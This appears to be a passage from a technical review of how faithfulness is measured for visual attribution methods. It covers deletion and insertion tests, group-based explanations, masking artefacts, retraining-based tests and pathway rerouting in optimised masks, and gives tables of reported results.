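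Deletion and insertion can favour opposite rankings when some regions affect the output only in combination. Suppose region a adds 1 point to the classifier's output by itself, while b and c add a total of 3 points, but only when both are visible. The table gives the sum of the outputs at the four stages of each test, from no regions changed to all three.

| Order | Insertion total (higher is better) | Deletion total (lower is better) |
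|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6 | 7 |
| b, c, a | 7 | 6 |
| b, a, c | 5 | 5 |

The insertion score is best when b and c are revealed first, because neither adds anything until both are visible. The deletion score is best when b is hidden first, then a, then c, because c adds nothing once b is hidden. That order gives the worst insertion score of the three. No ranking is best on both tests, but a short description that treats b and c as a unit and a as a separate region explains all the outputs.

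The same example shows why step-by-step searches can miss a unit. A search that always adds the region with the largest immediate gain starts with a, so the best pair it can reach gains 1 point, while b and c together gain 3. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* makes this point in general terms and searches directly for sets of a fixed size. But it scores each set as a whole, so the result can just as easily be a collection of strong independent regions as a unit.

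Replacing the ranking with numerical credits doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten regions add 1 point to the score only when all ten are visible. Hiding any one of them lowers the score by 1, so each should have a credit of 1. But hiding all ten also lowers the score by 1, so the credits should add up to 1. The worst error is smallest when each credit is 2/11. These credits predict a drop of 0.18 for one hidden region and 1.82 for all ten, and both predictions are off by 0.82.

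*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result about networks that build their own explanations by adding up scores. For some functions, scoring each feature separately cannot reduce the error below a certain minimum, while scoring groups of features can reduce it to zero. This is a strong argument for using groups, but it does not identify the groups that an existing classifier uses.

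### Group explanations and their rivals

H-Sets, a method by Mehrotra and colleagues, builds groups of pixels using second derivatives, which measure how a small change in one pixel alters the effect of a small change in another. It starts from an important pixel, adds pixels whose second derivative with it exceeds a threshold, and then repeats this from each added pixel. Each explanation has five groups, each with up to 2,000 input features for ImageNet or 3,000 for CUB, a bird photograph dataset.

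The paper compares H-Sets with two other methods that look for interactions. Archipelago finds interacting superpixels and gives each group a score. MoXI inserts and deletes patches to estimate their joint contributions, with a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of patches and not exponentially. The comparison also includes Integrated Gradients, which scores pixels individually. The ROAD scores are averages over 1,000 correctly classified pictures:

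| Pictures and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
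| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

H-Sets has the highest score in every row, but much of its advantage seems to come from the starting pixel, which it normally takes from Integrated Gradients. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels instead (last column), H-Sets fell below MoXI in all eight rows, even though the search for interactions was the same. Integrated Gradients, which has no groups, scores higher than MoXI in four rows and Archipelago in five. A method can score well on ROAD by finding important pixels without identifying the right units.

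On ImageNet with MobileNet, limiting each group to 250 features gave a ROAD score of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the usual limit of 2,000. The higher score does not show that the smaller group is a better description. If the network needed all the features in a larger group together, a fragment of that group could still score well under deletion, because removing one necessary part is enough to make the whole group ineffective.

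The H-Sets detection rule accepts only pairs of features whose second derivative is above a positive threshold. Features that can replace each other typically have a negative second derivative, because each matters less when the other is present. H-Sets may therefore miss the interchangeable parts that the coalition scores treat as OR units.

*ShapBPT* tests its tree of image segments in seven experiments. Four use ordinary classifiers or object detectors, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. One is on locating facial features, and one is on detecting defects in pictures of hazelnuts. The seventh replaces the trained network with a formula that outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible.

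That formula is a useful control because every pixel contributes independently, so any group of two or more regions should have Q = 0. *ShapBPT* still reports that its segments beat the other methods, including rectangles that ignore the picture's content, across the experiments. Segments can evidently help even when the model doesn't treat groups of pixels as units, because one measurement of a segment covers many pixels with similar credit. With only 100 runs of the model, the method already did better than most of the others.

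In a separate study, 20 people each ranked four explanations for each of four pictures by how well the explanations helped them understand the prediction. The segments came first in 51% of the rankings, and the rectangles in 6%. This is evidence of plausibility, and people may simply prefer explanations that follow the outline of an object.

### Groups against matched controls

An experiment in *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski et al., 2026) is the closest parallel to testing annotated groups against random ones. *AtomEx* uses a vision transformer's internal representations to sort small areas of a picture into recurring groups, such as a school bus's windows or a beagle's ears. A simpler model, trained to imitate the transformer's decisions, determines whether each group counts for or against the class.

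To test a group, Tredowicz and colleagues replaced its pixels with the same pixels from another picture. They then did the same to a control area of identical shape elsewhere in the original picture. They measured the change in the class margin, which is the score for the class minus the highest score for any other class. For groups that counted in favour of the class, the results were:

| Class | Average loss, group | Average loss, control | Groups that beat their control |
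|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.99 | 0.42 | 66% |
| School bus | 1.20 | 0.54 | 63% |

By chance, about 50% of the groups would beat their controls. The 95% intervals are 61–70% for beagles and 58–68% for school buses, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The average loss was more than twice as large for the groups as for the controls, but more than a third of the groups did no better than the same shape elsewhere in the image, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

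A shifted copy of the group is a better control than scattered random regions because it matches the group's size, shape and compactness, but it does not match the group's position. The groups mostly lie on the object, while a shifted copy can land on the background. Position mattered in a related test by Tredowicz and colleagues. Replacing all the favourable groups at once changed the transformer's answer about 70 percentage points more often than replacing the same shape elsewhere. Replacing a plain disc of the same area in the centre of the picture also changed the answer more often than replacing its control, by 24 points for beagles and 6 for school buses.

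Replacing one group at a time changed the classifier's answer in only 84 of 1,040 edits for beagles and 79 of 1,216 for school buses. The groups might be partly interchangeable, or they might add independent evidence, so that the answer changes only after several are replaced. To tell these apart, and so test the groups as units, a researcher would have to compare the losses from replacing groups separately and together, as in the overlap check above, and do the same for the controls.

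The experiment also shows why agreement on ordinary pictures is not enough. The imitating model matched the transformer's decisions on about 99% of test pictures, with pictures inside and outside the class weighted equally. But when removing a group changed the transformer's answer, it changed the imitating model's answer in only 2–4% of cases.

### Redundancy and unnatural images

A removal test can miss important evidence if the picture contains similar evidence elsewhere. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) gives an example from aerial photography. A network gave a picture a score of 0.90 for agricultural land. Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the score to 0.99. The score fell to 0.38 only after most of the picture was covered.

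Redundancy can explain why the score did not fall, since plenty of farmland remained visible, but not why it rose. Klotz and colleagues attribute the rise to the black filling, which produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, although the rectangle might also have covered something that was lowering the farmland score. They warn that faithfulness metrics based on removal share this weakness with explanation methods that rely on masking.

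Restoring regions partly solves the problem of redundancy. If either of two ears is enough to add 5 points, hiding one doesn't change the score, but showing one in an otherwise masked picture adds the full 5. Restoration can miss the parts of an AND unit, however, because showing one part alone adds nothing. Using both tests covers more cases, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* allows a weighted sum of sufficiency and necessity as its search objective. It is better to report the two separately, because a sum can obscure which one is low.

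Researchers have tried several ways to make removal less artificial. Gevaert and colleagues hide at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test, which keeps the images closer to real ones but leaves more redundant evidence visible. ROAD fills in the removed pixels so that the gaps are less obvious. ROAR removes the highlighted pixels from all the training and test images and retrains the network, so that masked images resemble the ones it was trained on.

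Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network can learn to read the class from the mask. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* by removing 70% of the pixels from every CIFAR-10 picture in two ways. One mask covered a central circle, and the other covered the centre and a small area near the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both masks removed the central, informative part of the picture, but retrained networks reached an accuracy of 0.66 with the first mask and 0.88 with the second, where the network had learned to use the position of the small area to identify the class.

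A more basic objection to ROAR, raised by Gevaert and colleagues, is that a retrained network can use evidence the original ignored. The test therefore measures how informative the pixels are in the data, not how the original network used them. The same objection would apply to a coalition score computed on a retrained network.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) avoids masking by joining four pictures in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes. A good explanation should give positive credit to the target-class pictures and negative credit to the others. This test assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in pictures of that class. It checks where the credit falls, but not whether the network combines particular parts.

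### Tests that disagree

Gevaert and colleagues compared many metrics on eight datasets and found that the metrics seem to measure different properties of an explanation. Results on one dataset often failed to carry over to another. They also cite earlier work showing that the filling and the order of removal strongly affect the scores. They recommend repeating the evaluation for each new use instead of relying on a general ranking of methods.

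Some of the disagreement comes from what information the tests use. Li and colleagues criticise removal tests for using only the order of the credits, not their values. That is true of deletion, insertion and ROAD, which give two explanations with the same ranking the same score. Faithfulness correlation uses the values but not their overall scale, so doubling every credit leaves the score unchanged.

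Deletion and insertion can disagree sharply on real networks too. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested more than a dozen methods on 3,000 ImageNet pictures per network. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.065, but the worst insertion score, 0.154. A method that Zhang and McMillan designed to do well on insertion had the best insertion score, 0.849, but the worst deletion score, 0.207. So even if Q correlated with one of these tests, it might not correlate with the other.

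### The same prediction by a different route

Zhang and McMillan built the insertion-seeking method to expose a problem with the insertion metric. The method adjusts soft masks, each keeping between 10% and 90% of the image, to maximize the class score of each masked image. It then averages the masks into a heatmap. These heatmaps are fragmented and noisy, but their insertion scores are far above those of established methods, which reached at most 0.566 on ResNet-50.

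To find out how the masked pictures produced such confident predictions, Zhang and McMillan looked inside the network. A late layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, each of which responds to a learned feature, and the corresponding layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048. For each original picture, they switched off the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, then the next, until the probability had fallen below half its starting value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and calculated

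ρ = insertion score with the channels off ÷ ordinary insertion score

A low ρ means that the restored regions rely on the channels that supported the original prediction. For most established methods, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46. For the maps optimised for insertion, it was 0.79 on VGG-16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the choice of channels mattered. Zhang and McMillan call the pattern behind the high ρ values pathway rerouting, meaning that the masked picture leads to the same class through different internal features.

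A further test supports this interpretation. When the same kind of optimisation started from a completely black image, which contained nothing from the original picture, it could still make convolutional networks predict the requested class in more than 92% of cases.

The proposed remedy is a filter that blocks any change to the mask that would move the network's internal activations further from their values for the original image. The strictest version reduced ρ to 0.36 on VGG-16 and 0.42 on ResNet-50, in line with established methods. Its insertion scores, 0.512 and 0.590, were lower than without the filter but still slightly above those of the best established method on each network.

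The evidence has limits. Masking an image always changes the network's internal activity to some extent, and Zhang and McMillan do not give a value of ρ above which an explanation counts as unfaithful. On a vision transformer, an equivalent measure did not distinguish the optimised maps from two established methods. Zhang and McMillan also note that more natural fillings, such as ROAD's, might leave less room for rerouting.

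The coalition scores share this weakness in principle, because they too use only the outputs for masked images. An interaction between an ear and a muzzle could appear in those outputs even if the network used other features for the full picture. The risk is probably smaller with ten fixed regions, since nobody adjusts the masks to produce a particular answer. It would grow if a researcher tried many stand-ins or ways of dividing the picture to find a high Q. A researcher could check for this problem by switching off the channels that support the original prediction and extracting the interactions again. If the effects that contain S barely changed, they would probably not explain that prediction.

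### Comparing removal results with Q

None of these removal studies reports Q, R or R′, so they cannot show whether the coalition scores correlate with removal results. The image experiment by Zheng and colleagues cannot show this either, because it compares the scores of annotated and random groups without reporting how the prediction changes when each group is hidden.

The comparison would require almost no extra computation, because the 1,024 outputs for ten regions already include the output with any group hidden and the output with only that group visible among the ten. A researcher could therefore compare Q with both removal results for all 120 triples in a picture.

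However, a positive correlation would be hard to interpret. Across the six pairs in the horse example, Q has a correlation of 0.82 with the loss when the pair is hidden and 0.51 with the gain when it is shown alone. Q and the loss agree partly because a region that the network hardly uses lowers both. Matching the groups by how much their members interact would reduce this effect.

The overlap between separate and joint losses is a more suitable comparison. For the six pairs, in table order, it is 6, 8, 6, −2, 0 and 0. It is zero for both pairs with Q = 0. The negative value, for the ear and grass, shows that they work against the class together, which Q cannot show. Measuring the overlap with a different stand-in from the one used to compute Q would make the comparison more independent, because the same masking errors could otherwise affect both measurements and make them agree.
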